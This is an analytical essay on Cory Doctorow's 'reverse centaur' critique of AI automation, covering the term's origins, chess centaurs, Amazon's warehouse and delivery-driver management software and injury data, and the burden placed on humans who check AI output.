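# Cory Doctorow's "reverse centaur" critique of AI automation

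## What "centaur" and "reverse centaur" mean

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and technology activist who writes *Pluralistic*, a daily newsletter. He also advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and coined "enshittification" to describe the decay of online platforms, according to *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast episode with the same title as his June 2026 book. Since 2021 he has used the terms "centaur" and "reverse centaur" to criticise how employers automate work. A centaur is a person who has a machine's help and decides when and how to use it. A reverse centaur is a person who has to help a machine, at a pace and on terms they do not set.

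In Greek myth, a centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body. In Doctorow's metaphor, a centaur is a worker who acts as the head and uses a machine for muscle. Pluralistic's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (2022) describes Amazon delivery drivers as reverse centaurs because their software is "the head, telling the body what to do". "Chickenized" is Doctorow's term for workers who count as independent businesses and bear the costs, while one buyer dictates how they work and what they earn. "AI" in these posts covers dispatch and scheduling software as well as chatbots.

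### Where the words come from

Writers called people joined to machines centaurs long before anyone played chess with a computer's help. In *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) found that the novelist Booth Tarkington applied the word to racing drivers and stunt pilots in 1929. In 1969 the columnist Max Lerner wanted no "new centaur, half-man, half-computer". In a lecture series of 1953–54, Robert Pollock used the word for a miserable person living by a "clock-determined schedule" in a cold, mechanical world, a figure closer to Doctorow's reverse centaur than to his centaur. Dave Wilton (2026), who started the thread, concluded that the man-machine sense did not originally come from chess.

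Chess gave the word its present meaning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer during the game. *War Elephants* (2024) dates this to 1998, and *Maps, Mirrors, and Participants* (2020) gives "centaur chess" as its popular name. The earliest chess example that O'Toole found is a message of 2 December 2001 on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. Its author mentioned "Centaur/Advanced chess" without explaining it, and a reader asked what it was. A 2015 magazine article credits Kasparov with coining "centaur", but nobody in the thread could confirm that.

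The earliest known use of "reverse centaur" is in the 17 February 2021 issue of Doctorow's newsletter, Pluralistic. That issue, *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, defines the term as "a system where the machine uses the human for support". Its first example is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's piecework marketplace, through which software can call on low-paid people for mental tasks it cannot do, and its second is the warehouse.

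Seven months later the phrase appeared in a scientific journal. Samothrakis (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*, proposed a system of economic planning and warned in passing of "reverse centaurs". He argued that it is easier to manage taxi drivers with an algorithm than to build a car that drives itself, so firms will tend to profit from managing people harder. The mailing list gives this paper as its oldest example, but Doctorow's post is older. The two texts may be connected, since both cite the same *Financial Times* column on warehouse robots, by Sarah O'Connor, through the same sharing link. The May 2020 preprint of the paper, Samothrakis (2020), *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, includes the surrounding discussion of markets and wages but doesn't mention reverse centaurs, so he added them later. He may have picked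 up the phrase from *Pluralistic*, or both men may have found it somewhere else. He does not cite Doctorow, and the shared link is weak evidence for either explanation.

Doctorow credits the terms to others. In 2021 he attributed "centaur" to "automation theorists". In a passage reproduced in Observational Epidemiology's *The term of the day is "Reverse Centaur"* (2023), he attributed it to "AI circles". By September 2025 he was attributing both terms to "automation theory". His 2021 link goes to a HuffPost article on centaur chess and his 2025 link to one of his own earlier posts, not to a theorist. Researchers do use "centaur" for human-machine teams, and *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, traces the metaphor to chess. No theorist is known to have used "reverse centaur" before Doctorow, but the idea behind it is much older. *Viewpoint* (Samothrakis, 2018),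 which doesn't mention centaurs, points to Marx's *Capital* for examples of machinery that displaces and disciplines workers.

### The transcript and the summer supplement

In 2021 Doctorow described a centaur as a human and a machine that together do more than either could alone. Academic definitions often keep this comparison of results. *The Digital Centaur as a Type of Technologically Augmented Human* describes a digital centaur as solving problems better than a human or an AI alone, with the human remaining dominant. Doctorow's later writing drops the comparison and focuses entirely on control.

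The change is clearest in his September 2025 column for *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine, and in the accompanying newsletter post. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) set out to explain why some people find AI a daily ordeal while others are delighted with it, by comparing two freelance writers, one of them himself.

Doctorow wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast, but he could not remember which one. He downloaded Whisper, an open-source transcription model from OpenAI, to his laptop and used it to transcribe the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to. The transcripts were ready in an hour or two and were fairly reliable. He searched them, found the line, and checked it against the original audio.

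The other writer had his byline on a summer reading list that recommended books a chatbot had invented. The list was part of a supplement that the publisher Hearst produced and the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media noticed that the same man had written almost all of its 64 pages. Koebler had once compiled such lists as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*, where three interns did the work under an experienced journalist, with the support of a fact-checking department. Doctorow argues that the freelancer was doing the job of dozens of writers, editors and checkers, which no one person could do without AI. In his view, the freelancer's real function was to be the "human in the loop", the person who checks a machine's output, on a schedule that made checking impossible, and to take the blame for any errors.

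Doctorow and the freelancer both used a generative model for journalism, and both models could make errors. The cases differ in who controlled the use and who benefited. Doctorow chose the task, had time to check the result and kept the afternoon he saved. The freelancer's output went to a publisher that needed far fewer people to fill 64 pages, and he was the one embarrassed by the errors. Doctorow had already summed this up in a 2021 slogan, saying that what matters about a technology is "who it does it to, and who it does it for". The 2026 book repeats the slogan almost word for word. Solove (2026), a law professor, quotes the passage in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*.

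This distinction explains much of the disagreement about AI. People who choose a tool can drop it when it stops being useful, but people who have it forced on them, often along with the work of colleagues who have just lost their jobs, must keep using it even where it works badly. Two people can therefore honestly give opposite accounts of the same program.

In the book, Doctorow goes further and says readers "can bet" that people who call a tool worse than useless are reverse centaurs and that its admirers are all centaurs. Two anecdotes don't establish that. Some of the pattern would appear even if no employer forced anyone to use a tool, because volunteers who dislike it would stop using it, leaving the contented users. Doctorow could fairly answer that the freedom to stop is what he means by control. But then centaurs' contentment is weak evidence of how good the tool is. Also, some people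 who hate AI have never had a boss impose it on them.

### Whether it comes down to consent

A person can choose their tools freely and still be a reverse centaur in Doctorow's sense, because the control that matters covers the workload and the deadline as well as the software. The Hearst case shows this. Doctorow admits he does not know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, so the man may have picked the chatbot himself. But he apparently did not choose a volume of work that left him no other way to finish and no time to check.

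Doctorow's remedy is collective rather than individual. In the 2021 post he called unionisation the difference between a "centaur utopia and reverse-centaur dystopia". Under a union agreement on automation, many workers would use machines they had not personally chosen, on terms they had helped set, which a theory about consumer preference would not account for.

The definition is harder to apply when the pressure comes from the market rather than a boss. Suppose a freelance translator's clients now pay half the old rate because her competitors use machine translation. She decides when and how to run the software, so she is a centaur by the definition, but she spends her day correcting a machine's drafts as fast as the going rate requires. Doctorow's remarks on gig work suggest he would call her a reverse centaur. Pluralistic rejects the argument that anyone who dislikes a gig company need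 not work for one, because owners have more negotiating power than workers. By the same reasoning, the translator's right to refuse the software doesn't give her control if she would lose her income by refusing.

That seems right, but if control depends on what a worker would lose by refusing, it comes in degrees, and most working people are somewhere in the middle. Doctorow's bicycle comparison shows only the extremes, a commuter who chooses to cycle, perhaps recklessly, and a delivery rider with an impossible quota and shrinking pay. The translator is somewhere between them, and perhaps the Hearst freelancer was too. Doctorow's account leaves open the possibility that he accepted the whole supplement because he knew a chatbot could fill it.

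A worker can also benefit from a tool she did not choose. For example, an employer might order a clerk to use a transcription program that lets her get home an hour earlier. Doctorow does not cover this case, but he does cover the opposite one, in which people choose a tool and choose badly. He counts them as centaurs because the mistakes are theirs. If control alone decides the matter, the clerk is a reverse centaur even though she has no complaint, so the label is a poor guide to harm. It works better to ask separately who controls the tool and who benefits from it.

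The labels also fit uses of technology better than they fit people. Pluralistic's *Algorithms and worker power* describes Para, a set of apps that gig workers can use against the systems that manage them, and credits it with undoing the "reverse-centaur relationship". A courier with Para and a delivery app on the same phone takes orders from one program and gets help from the other. A single program can also affect people differently. Scheduling software may make the manager who runs it a centaur and everyone on the rota a reverse centaur. *Maps, Mirrors, and Participants* describes one person plus one machine as only the simplest design, and says that organisations contain more complex ones.

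This exposes a weakness in the metaphor. A centaur has two parts, but the relation that worries Doctorow also includes a third, the employer. His description of a frail person "puppeteered by an uncaring, relentless machine" leaves the employer out. Solove, who admires the book, objects to public talk that describes AI as an agent because it hides the people who build and deploy it. Doctorow's considered view agrees with Solove's. In 2021 he wrote that "the problem here isn't automation, it's power", and named the shareholders as the ones who gain. When the image and the test conflict, the test better represents what he thinks.

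### What happened to the chess centaurs

Doctorow wrote in 2021 that the world's best chess players were grandmasters paired with software. The classic evidence for human-machine teams is a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with ordinary desktop machines won it against stronger players with more powerful hardware, because they were better at directing the computers.

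Later research supports part of that story. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine-only tournaments. They found that results in the centaur games depended on a new skill at working with the machine, which was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well the person played chess unaided.

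Engines have since made even that skill less useful. In 2020, version 12 of the free engine Stockfish adopted a neural network for judging positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 130 points on the Elo scale used to rate players, which implies an expected score of about 68% for the new version against the old one. Engines were already far stronger than people, but players still sometimes doubted their judgement in closed, strategic positions, where a human partner had most to offer.

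Correspondence chess, played over weeks or months and usually with engines allowed, is the closest thing to an ongoing test of centaurs. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of correspondence games between top-rated players end in a draw. He writes that with such strong engines on both sides, even the best players find it exceedingly difficult to gain a meaningful advantage. The draw rate can't show that the human adds nothing, because these games don't directly compare a human using an engine with an engine alone. Weaker correspondence players draw much less often, so entrants still differ, though perhaps partly in how heavily they rely on strong engine analysis. Still, the room for a human contribution at the top looks very small.

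This is a serious problem for the 2021 definition. If a centaur must outperform both the human and the machine working alone, chess centaurs existed only until the software improved, and other centaurs may disappear for the same reason. The control-based definition still applies, since a correspondence player decides when to consult the engine and when to overrule it. But an employee, unlike a hobbyist, usually can't keep that control if it doesn't improve the results. Once the machine does better without her judgement, her employer has less reason to pay for it and more reason to give her the leftover tasks at the machine's pace. Being a centaur in Doctorow's sense therefore depends on bargaining power, which depends partly on how good the machines are, a technical matter that Doctorow tells readers in his slogan to stop thinking about.

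### The case against a middle ground

Other critics of AI reject the idea that a well-placed user makes a use acceptable. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney argue against what they call an "untenable middle ground", where people acknowledge the harms of AI but leave space for "responsible" use. They do not name Doctorow as holding this position, but several of their points apply to his centaur.

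One is what they call exceptionalism, some users' belief that a tool is dangerous for most people but safe for them because they are careful. They ask how such users would know they are safe. Doctorow has a decent answer for the podcast quotation, because he checked it against the original recording. That check would catch a garbled quotation, but not one that Whisper had transcribed so badly that his search missed it, though he would then have lost only the quotation. Few uses of AI let people check the output against an original so easily.

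Their proposed solution is to stop treating "AI" as one thing. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text, was useful long before chatbots, and people can defend it without defending generative AI. The same might apply to Whisper, as a tool for one bounded task. Doctorow makes a version of this argument when he points out that Whisper runs on a laptop without turning on the fan and will remain available whatever happens to OpenAI.

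The underlying disagreement is over whose situation counts. Bender and Muldowney say they object to the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in thrall to those companies, and never objected to users' personal ethics. A user's freedom to choose changes none of that. Doctorow concedes that the climate impact of creating such models was terrible, but argues that the models now exist and cost little to run. His slogan could cover these wider harms, since "who it does it to" need not mean only the person at the keyboard. But his worked examples cover only the worker, the machine and the boss. They can show that Doctorow was better off than the Hearst freelancer, but not that his use of Whisper was harmless to everyone else.

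## How machines set the pace in warehouses and delivery vans

Doctorow's standard examples of reverse centaurs are Amazon's warehouse pickers and delivery drivers. In both jobs, software assigns a task, sets a rate for it, monitors the worker's hands, eyes or driving, and penalises anyone who departs from the plan. In a March 2025 post on Pluralistic, Doctorow calls this "algorithmic management", meaning software that replaces middle managers.

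### From 36 seconds an item to 12

In a conventional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles, finds each item on a customer's order and scans it. In a robotic one, she stands at a workstation while low, wheeled robots carry the shelves to her. Kowalski writes in *Unfulfilled* (2025) that such robots "choose the route, set the pace, and do the hauling". Employers also use the picker's scans to measure her work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouses, explains that employers fix the pace in advance as productivity metrics and compare it with data from each worker's handheld device. At an Amazon warehouse in DuPont, Washington, managers wrote up workers who missed their hourly target and could fire those who fell too far behind, according to Reveal's *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020).

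Doctorow took his figures from Sarah O'Connor's *Financial Times* column. The average worker picks about 100 items an hour on foot, or one every 36 seconds. With robots, the rate is more than 300 an hour, which leaves less than 12 seconds for each item. Reveal reported targets of up to 400 an hour, or one item every nine seconds.

A robot can make a picker's job harder by taking over only the walking. Walking is tiring, but it rests the arms and back between items. When robots bring the shelves to her, she spends her whole shift reaching, bending and scanning. Kathleen Fagan, a physician who inspected Amazon warehouses for the federal safety regulator OSHA, told Reveal that injuries increase when people have to lift and move products faster. Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at the DuPont warehouse before and after the robots arrived, soon wished she could go back to walking all day. An internal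 Amazon report attributed 74% of the 2018 injuries among pickers and stowers at robotic sites to ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending.

The robots don't determine the quota, though. A company could keep them and ask for 150 items an hour, or move people between jobs during the day. OSHA recommended job rotation and an extra rest break to Amazon in 2015. Amazon later tried rotation in a pilot that reduced injuries, but half the pilot sites suspended it during the week of Prime Day, the company's summer sale. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, cites a Senate committee's finding that injuries fell sharply in 2020, when Amazon relaxed production pressure to make room for Covid precautions. Amazon's leaders then rejected most of an internal team's advice to ease the pressure permanently. Other changes in warehouses during the pandemic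 may have contributed to the drop in injuries, but together with the rotation pilot, it supports Doctorow's view that the problem is who sets the terms.

Kowalski's survey suggests the problem is also older than AI. He questioned more than 1,500 hourly workers who did the same work at 16 warehouses of one US retailer, some with robots, some with conveyors and some with hand-pulled carts. Workers with robots reported less authority over decisions, less satisfaction and more alienation than workers with carts, but their answers were similar to those of workers with conveyors.

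Conditions also differ between employers. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) reports a survey of 1,450 Amazon and 450 Walmart warehouse workers, which found that Amazon's e-commerce jobs were more intense and more dangerous than comparable jobs at Walmart. The researchers attribute the gap to Amazon's emphasis on speed and Walmart's on low prices. This fits Doctorow's claim that bad conditions are a choice, but the difference here comes from business strategy, whereas his 2021 post treated unions as the deciding factor.

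### What happened to injuries

Doctorow also made a stronger claim in February 2021, when he wrote that injury rates in Amazon's warehouses had risen every year "in proportion to the degree of automation". He cited Reveal, which had obtained weekly internal records from more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Across the company, serious injuries reached 7.7 per 100 employees in 2019, 33% more than in 2016. At the most common type of warehouse, which ships small and medium-sized items, the rate was more than 50% higher at sites with robots. Neither finding shows injuries rising in proportion to automation. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) also pointed out that the numbers were correlational. Robotic sites might simply be busier, for example.

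*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), a more careful comparison, found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The working paper (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) lists a triple-difference design, which compares changes in the gaps between groups to cancel out fixed differences between sites and swings common to all of them.

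Different definitions of serious injury explain much of the apparent conflict with Reveal. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) says that the study counts injuries as severe if they make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains and strains, which often put people on light duty. Reveal counted injuries that led to either missed work or job restrictions as serious. Based on the study's percentages, robots increase total injuries unless severe ones made up about two-thirds or more of the total at conventional sites. Across all of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites in 2020, injuries that made people miss work were 40% of the total.

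Burtch and his co-authors attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace, and the rise was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described pick rates two to three times higher, and some reported burnout. But these workers, who fit Doctorow's description of reverse centaurs, also called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than a job at an older warehouse.

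An injury classed as "non-severe" can still mean a long recovery. The Strategic Organizing Center's tables show 29,070 light-duty cases at Amazon in 2024 and about 1.69 million days of restricted work. That averages about 58 days per light-duty case, or 46 days per case if lost-time cases are included in the count.

How an injury is categorised also depends partly on the employer. In 2019 Amazon introduced "temporary light duty", which gave injured people tasks such as tagging photos instead of time off. Reveal found that lost-time injuries then fell and restricted-work injuries rose by just as much. The shift continued across the company between 2020 and 2024, as lost-time cases fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers and light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. If robotic sites used the programme more than others did, some of the study's 40% and 77% changes reflect how injuries were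 classified, though the programme began too late in the study period to account for most of them.

Amazon objects to calling injuries "serious" when they only put workers on light duty, and prefers the lost-time rate, which counts injuries that keep workers off the job. Its warehouses had a lower lost-time rate than the rest of the industry in 2024, at 1.0 case per 100 workers. With light-duty cases included, the rate was 5.9 at Amazon and 3.0 in the rest of the industry.

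Amazon responds to criticism of its robots with its 2022 figures. GeekWire reports that robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries than other sites and an 18% lower rate of lost-time injuries. These are raw comparisons, open to the same objection as Reveal's. But recordable injuries include light-duty cases, so the figures contradict the older pattern. Robotic sites may have improved after 2020, or the mix of sites may have changed.

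The newest data don't resolve the question because Amazon does not report robotic sites separately, although it now has more than a million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Amazon says that its recordable incident rate in US warehousing fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years, and that its lost-time incident rate fell 79% over six years but was flat in 2025. The best evidence therefore supports Doctorow on strains from a faster pace, at least up to 2020, and goes against him on the injuries that keep people off work.

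### Two minutes a parcel

Amazon delivers many of its parcels through contractor firms that it calls Delivery Service Partners. The March 2021 issue of Pluralistic, drawing on a *Wired* article by Caitlin Harrington, reported that 158,000 drivers worked for 2,500 such firms, wearing Amazon uniforms and driving Amazon vans. It put their workload at 300 packages in a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes per package, including driving, parking and walking to the door. If the shift includes a half-hour lunch and two 15-minute breaks, that falls to 1 minute 48 seconds.

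An app called Rabbit tracked the drivers in real time, another called Mentor scored their driving, and cameras from the company Netradyne filmed them. Common Dreams (2021) reports that the camera unit has four lenses, records whenever the van is operating and detects up to 16 safety issues from signs such as eye movements, speed and braking. Some violations set off a spoken or other audible alert. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that the device selects which clips to send to managers, who don't watch a live feed, and that Netradyne advertises driver scores that update in real time.

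Doctorow's example is a driver who yawns, loses points and has the yawn reported to a manager. He also says the cameras use "junk-science microexpression detection", but the functions Common Dreams lists are narrower and concern attention and driving. Amazon describes the system as coaching. Drivers get tips at their delivery stops, and the contractor hears about unsafe behaviour only if it continues. Catching drowsy drivers is a reasonable aim, since a van can kill other people too. But if the schedule is tiring drivers out, penalising them for yawning does not remove the cause.

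### Who pays when the plan fails

Doctorow explains the drivers' weak position with "chickenization", a term from labour economics. In the April 2022 essay he writes that three processors have divided the US poultry industry into territories, so that each farmer has only one buyer. The processor dictates which birds to raise, what to feed them, how to build the coops and when to turn the lights off. It names its price only when the farmer brings the birds to market, and pays just enough to cover the farmer's debts and the next flock.

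The owners of Amazon's contractor firms fit this description closely because they take on the vans, leases and payroll, and Amazon can drop them without notice. The drivers fit it less well because they are the firms' employees rather than businesses of their own. Doctorow called the drivers "chickenized reverse-centaurs" in March 2021. But in April 2022 he wrote that the owners were chickenized and the drivers "more like the chickens", and he applied the combined idea to gig couriers such as DoorDash's, whose app scripts their movements and hides their full pay until they finish a job. Pluralistic (2023) adds that gig work brought reverse-centaur conditions out of the warehouse and into people's homes and cars.

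Doctorow's October 2025 Pluralistic post, *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs*, adds detail from *Driven Down*, a report by Adrienne Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The report draws on interviews with drivers and on Williams's own time driving for Amazon. Drivers have to run at least nine apps, often on their own phones because Amazon's are broken, so Doctorow now counts the drivers as chickenized too.

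Software draws up the routes and no person checks them. It may group addresses that are far apart in an apartment complex into a single stop. Drivers get a penalty for moving the van between those addresses, but they also get one if they walk, because it takes too long. They also lose points for braking or swerving suddenly. One driver's Mentor score fell from 850 to 650 after he swerved to avoid a truck whose driver had fallen asleep.

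Doctorow also writes in the post that Amazon pays the contractor $0.50 a parcel when drivers do everything the apps require, and $0.10 or nothing when they fall short. For 300 parcels, that is $150 compared with $30 or nothing. The contractor therefore has a reason to hurry the drivers without an order from any Amazon manager, and Doctorow calls the firm an "accountability sink" because it keeps the blame from reaching Amazon. His account of the money can't be complete, however, because a ten-hour shift at the $20 an hour that *Driven Down* uses costs $200 in wages, more than the contractor would earn on 300 parcels at the top rate. These firms must have other income from Amazon.

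Interviews can show how the penalties work but not how often drivers receive them. The injury figures suggest that the job is dangerous. TechYes gives Strategic Organizing Center figures for 2021, when 10.6 of every 100 workers at the contractor firms had an injury that kept them off work. The rate was 4.7 among Amazon's other delivery workers and 4.0 at other companies. In the vans, unlike the warehouses, the excess is in severe injuries. A small firm may have no light work to offer an injured driver, which would raise its lost-time rate, but the contractors' rate was still higher when light-duty cases were included, at 14.2 against 7.6 and 6.3. The causes include dog bites and falls as well as crashes, and the figures can't show how much the software contributed.

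### Unions and counter-apps

Doctorow recommends a union, but one is hard to win at a contractor. In March 2021 he explained that Amazon limits each firm to 40 vans, so if one firm's drivers unionise, Amazon can cancel its contract. As a way round this, he pointed to Justice for Janitors, a campaign by cleaners who worked for subcontractors. It targeted the companies whose buildings they cleaned and, by his account, doubled the cleaners' wages. For drivers, the equivalent would be a ruling that Amazon is their joint employer. A National Labor Relations Board case in California seeks such a ruling, and Doctorow called it the "one bright spot" in his October 2025 post.

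Union organizing in the warehouses has had mixed results. In his 2021 post, Doctorow put his hopes in a union drive at Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted against the union that April. Union members at a New York warehouse have won a state investigation into safety, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, but that still falls short of a negotiated pick rate.

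The 2022 essay also describes what Doctorow calls counter-apps. Para showed DoorDash couriers the full pay for a job before they accepted it. Members of the #DeclineNow campaign agreed to refuse any job that paid less than a set amount, so that DoorDash's algorithm would keep raising its offer until somebody took it. Drivers in Indonesia used *tuyul* apps, modified versions of the official dispatch apps, to fake their location and book passengers at a station without joining the traffic jam outside it.

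Each of these tools has a weakness. Para could reveal only information that DoorDash's app had already received, so DoorDash could defeat it by sending less. Under #DeclineNow, every courier has a reason to let the others hold out and then take the job. A driver who fakes a location may just get a fare that would have gone to someone who was there. Doctorow partly addresses these problems by proposing cooperatives whose apps would hide unprofitable offers from all members, but he gives no figures for what anyone earned from these tools.

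Counter-apps suit gig couriers much better than Amazon's van drivers, who get a fixed route for the day and have no separate offers to compare or refuse. The October 2025 post about those drivers doesn't mention counter-apps.

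## How people who check AI output come to take the blame

Doctorow's early examples of reverse centaurs were mostly pickers, drivers and couriers. His *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* (April 2024) starts with the Amazon warehouse, then extends the idea to people who work at screens, such as programmers and radiologists. They would spend their days as the "human in the loop", checking a machine's work instead of doing their own.

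A warehouse picker who can't keep up gets hurt or loses her job. In office work, other people get hurt too, because a checker who can't keep up lets errors through. She takes the blame for those errors because her name is on the approval.

### From fast output to blame

Doctorow argues that AI produces output faster than a person can check it, and that its errors are rare and look much like the correct output around them. In his account, people stop paying close attention to a system that is nearly always right, so they miss the errors, and when an error does harm, the person who approved the output takes the blame.

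Researchers call this loss of attention "automation complacency", and Doctorow calls it "automation blindness". In a 2023 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Doctorow wrote that the job of reviewing every decision inevitably becomes "just press the green button". In his April 2024 post, he compares this inattention to airport security, where he says screeners easily spot shampoo bottles but miss nearly every gun and bomb that testers carry through. Those screeners study the images themselves, so the example shows that attention lapses when threats are rare, with or without automation.

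Some people in the industry agree with Doctorow. *Amazon Hates the Human Loop. They Might Be Right* (Herm-an, 2026) reports an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that human checkers grow complacent and rubber-stamp decisions. He compared them to emergency-room staff who stop reacting to alarms because most of them are false.

Doctorow found academic support in a 2022 paper by Ben Green on government algorithms. Green surveyed policies that require a person to review an algorithm's decisions and give that person discretion to override them. Doctorow (2024) writes in *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* that the research Green gathered shows such oversight doesn't work. Even experts defer to a system that contradicts their own knowledge, and they defer more when they can see its reasoning. When they override it, they often bring back the bias that the algorithm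 was supposed to remove. Green concluded that the requirement creates "a false sense of security" and shifts responsibility for failures to the reviewer.

Doctorow borrows two terms for that shift and applies both to the checker. Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" likens the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its owners. Dan Davies's "accountability sink" doesn't need a human scapegoat, and Doctorow also uses the term for the delivery contractors that shield Amazon from blame. In Doctorow's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* (2024), Air Canada's chatbots, which give passengers false information, are themselves the crumple zones for angry customers.

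Doctorow's claim about motives became stronger over time. In October 2024 he asked whether the accountability sink might be "a feature and not a bug". By March 2025, in *AI can't do your job*, he was stating outright that the checker's role is to take the blame for errors, not to prevent them. Evidence that checkers miss errors can't establish that employers intend this, because an employer who appoints an overloaded checker in good faith, perhaps to comply with a regulation, gets the same result.

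### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a checker has to review 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, she has 28.8 seconds for each. If 10 are wrong and she catches 7, the other 3 go out with her approval.

With 100 outputs, she has 288 seconds for each, or nearly five minutes. At the same error rate, only one of them is wrong. If she still catches 70% of errors, she approves an average of three every ten shifts instead of three every shift. That benefits her, but the public is no safer, because 3 errors per 1,000 outputs still get through. If the extra time helps her catch 90%, the figure falls to 1 per 1,000. Either way, the employer has to pay for ten shifts instead of one to have 1,000 outputs checked.

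Slower work may also make it harder to stay alert, since she now meets one error a day instead of one every 48 minutes.

If better software gets only one output in 1,000 wrong and she has stopped looking altogether, one error gets through. That is still fewer than three, but she would be the one who approved it. Complacency can make a checker useless even while the overall results improve.

### The radiologist

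Doctorow's main office example describes a radiologist using the same software in two ways. In the March 2025 version, she is a centaur when she reads each X-ray and the software gives a second opinion. If they disagree, she looks again, so the hospital makes fewer mistakes but she gets through fewer X-rays.

In Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur, a hospital fires all but one of its radiologists and has the last one review the AI software's judgments "at machine scale". She must stay alert through long shifts and catch every one of the software's rare errors. Doctorow thinks nobody seriously expects her to manage this.

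The order of the readings matters as well as the speed. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's answer gives the hospital two separate chances to find a tumour. If she sees the answer first, it may influence where she looks and what she concludes, even if she has plenty of time, so the two readings are no longer independent.

### Programmers, therapists and lawyers

Doctorow (2025) predicted in March that Amazon would start to treat its programmers like its warehouse workers. In *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers*, he argued that employers try out abusive technology on people with little power, then use it on people with more. Programmers had escaped this because they were hard to replace, but mass layoffs were making them easier to replace. He expected their job to become reviewing code from a chatbot, and suggested reading "AI-assisted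 programmer" as "programmer-assisted AI".

Two months later, Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* that some Amazon programmers themselves saw a resemblance between their jobs and warehouse work. According to the extract in Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, three engineers said managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within days. In the passage quoted by jsr6720 in *John Henry and the Steam Engine*, he said this was possible only by using AI and cutting down on meetings where colleagues gave feedback and explored alternatives.

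In *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers*, Doctorow (2025) took the story as confirmation. He wrote that Amazon hadn't ordered anyone to use AI but had set quotas that nobody could meet without it, and he compared this to the Hearst freelancer's situation. Amazon says that AI assists its programmers, and Scheiber found that some of them welcomed the change. The engineers' accounts support Doctorow on pace and control. They don't show how many errors reviewers miss, and the freelancer is the only person his post describes taking the blame for an AI's mistakes.

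Doctorow also claims that AI's coding errors are the hardest kind for people to spot. A language model predicts likely text, so it tends to go wrong where the world departs from the usual pattern, and its mistakes look like what a reader would expect. In his April 2024 example, models kept writing code that used a library named "huggingface-cli". That name followed programmers' naming conventions, but the real library's name was slightly different. A security researcher published a harmless library under the made-up name, and many companies included it in their software. An attacker could do the same with malicious code, a trick known as "slopsquatting".

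The example shows that plausible errors get past reviewers, but Doctorow offers no data comparing them with human errors. Software can also catch some mistakes that people overlook. A test run will expose a call to a library that doesn't exist. If somebody has registered a malicious library under the expected name, the program may run normally and the test may miss it, but an automatic check against a list of approved libraries would catch it. Whether a reviewer's job is impossible therefore depends partly on which checks her employer has already automated.

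Reviewing is also a skill people can learn. Willison (2025), an AI enthusiast whom Scheiber interviewed, said that writing code is more fun than reading it, and that reviewing is most of the job when working with these tools. He said it took him about 15 years to stop disliking reading other people's code. A programmer who commented on Doctorow's March post objected that people could already produce significantly more code per day with language models, and that the models were improving fast. This objection is compatible with Doctorow's account of the working conditions, but it counts against treating AI code as mainly a source of hidden bugs.

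Doctorow's *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"* (January 2026) compares a psychotherapist who uses AI to transcribe her sessions with one who monitors 20 chatbot conversations and has to step in if a bot encourages suicide. The second therapist is hypothetical, based on an example from Hagen Blix, a podcast guest. Blix imagined a therapist with ten chat windows and about five seconds to interrupt each one, but admitted that therapy had not reached that point.

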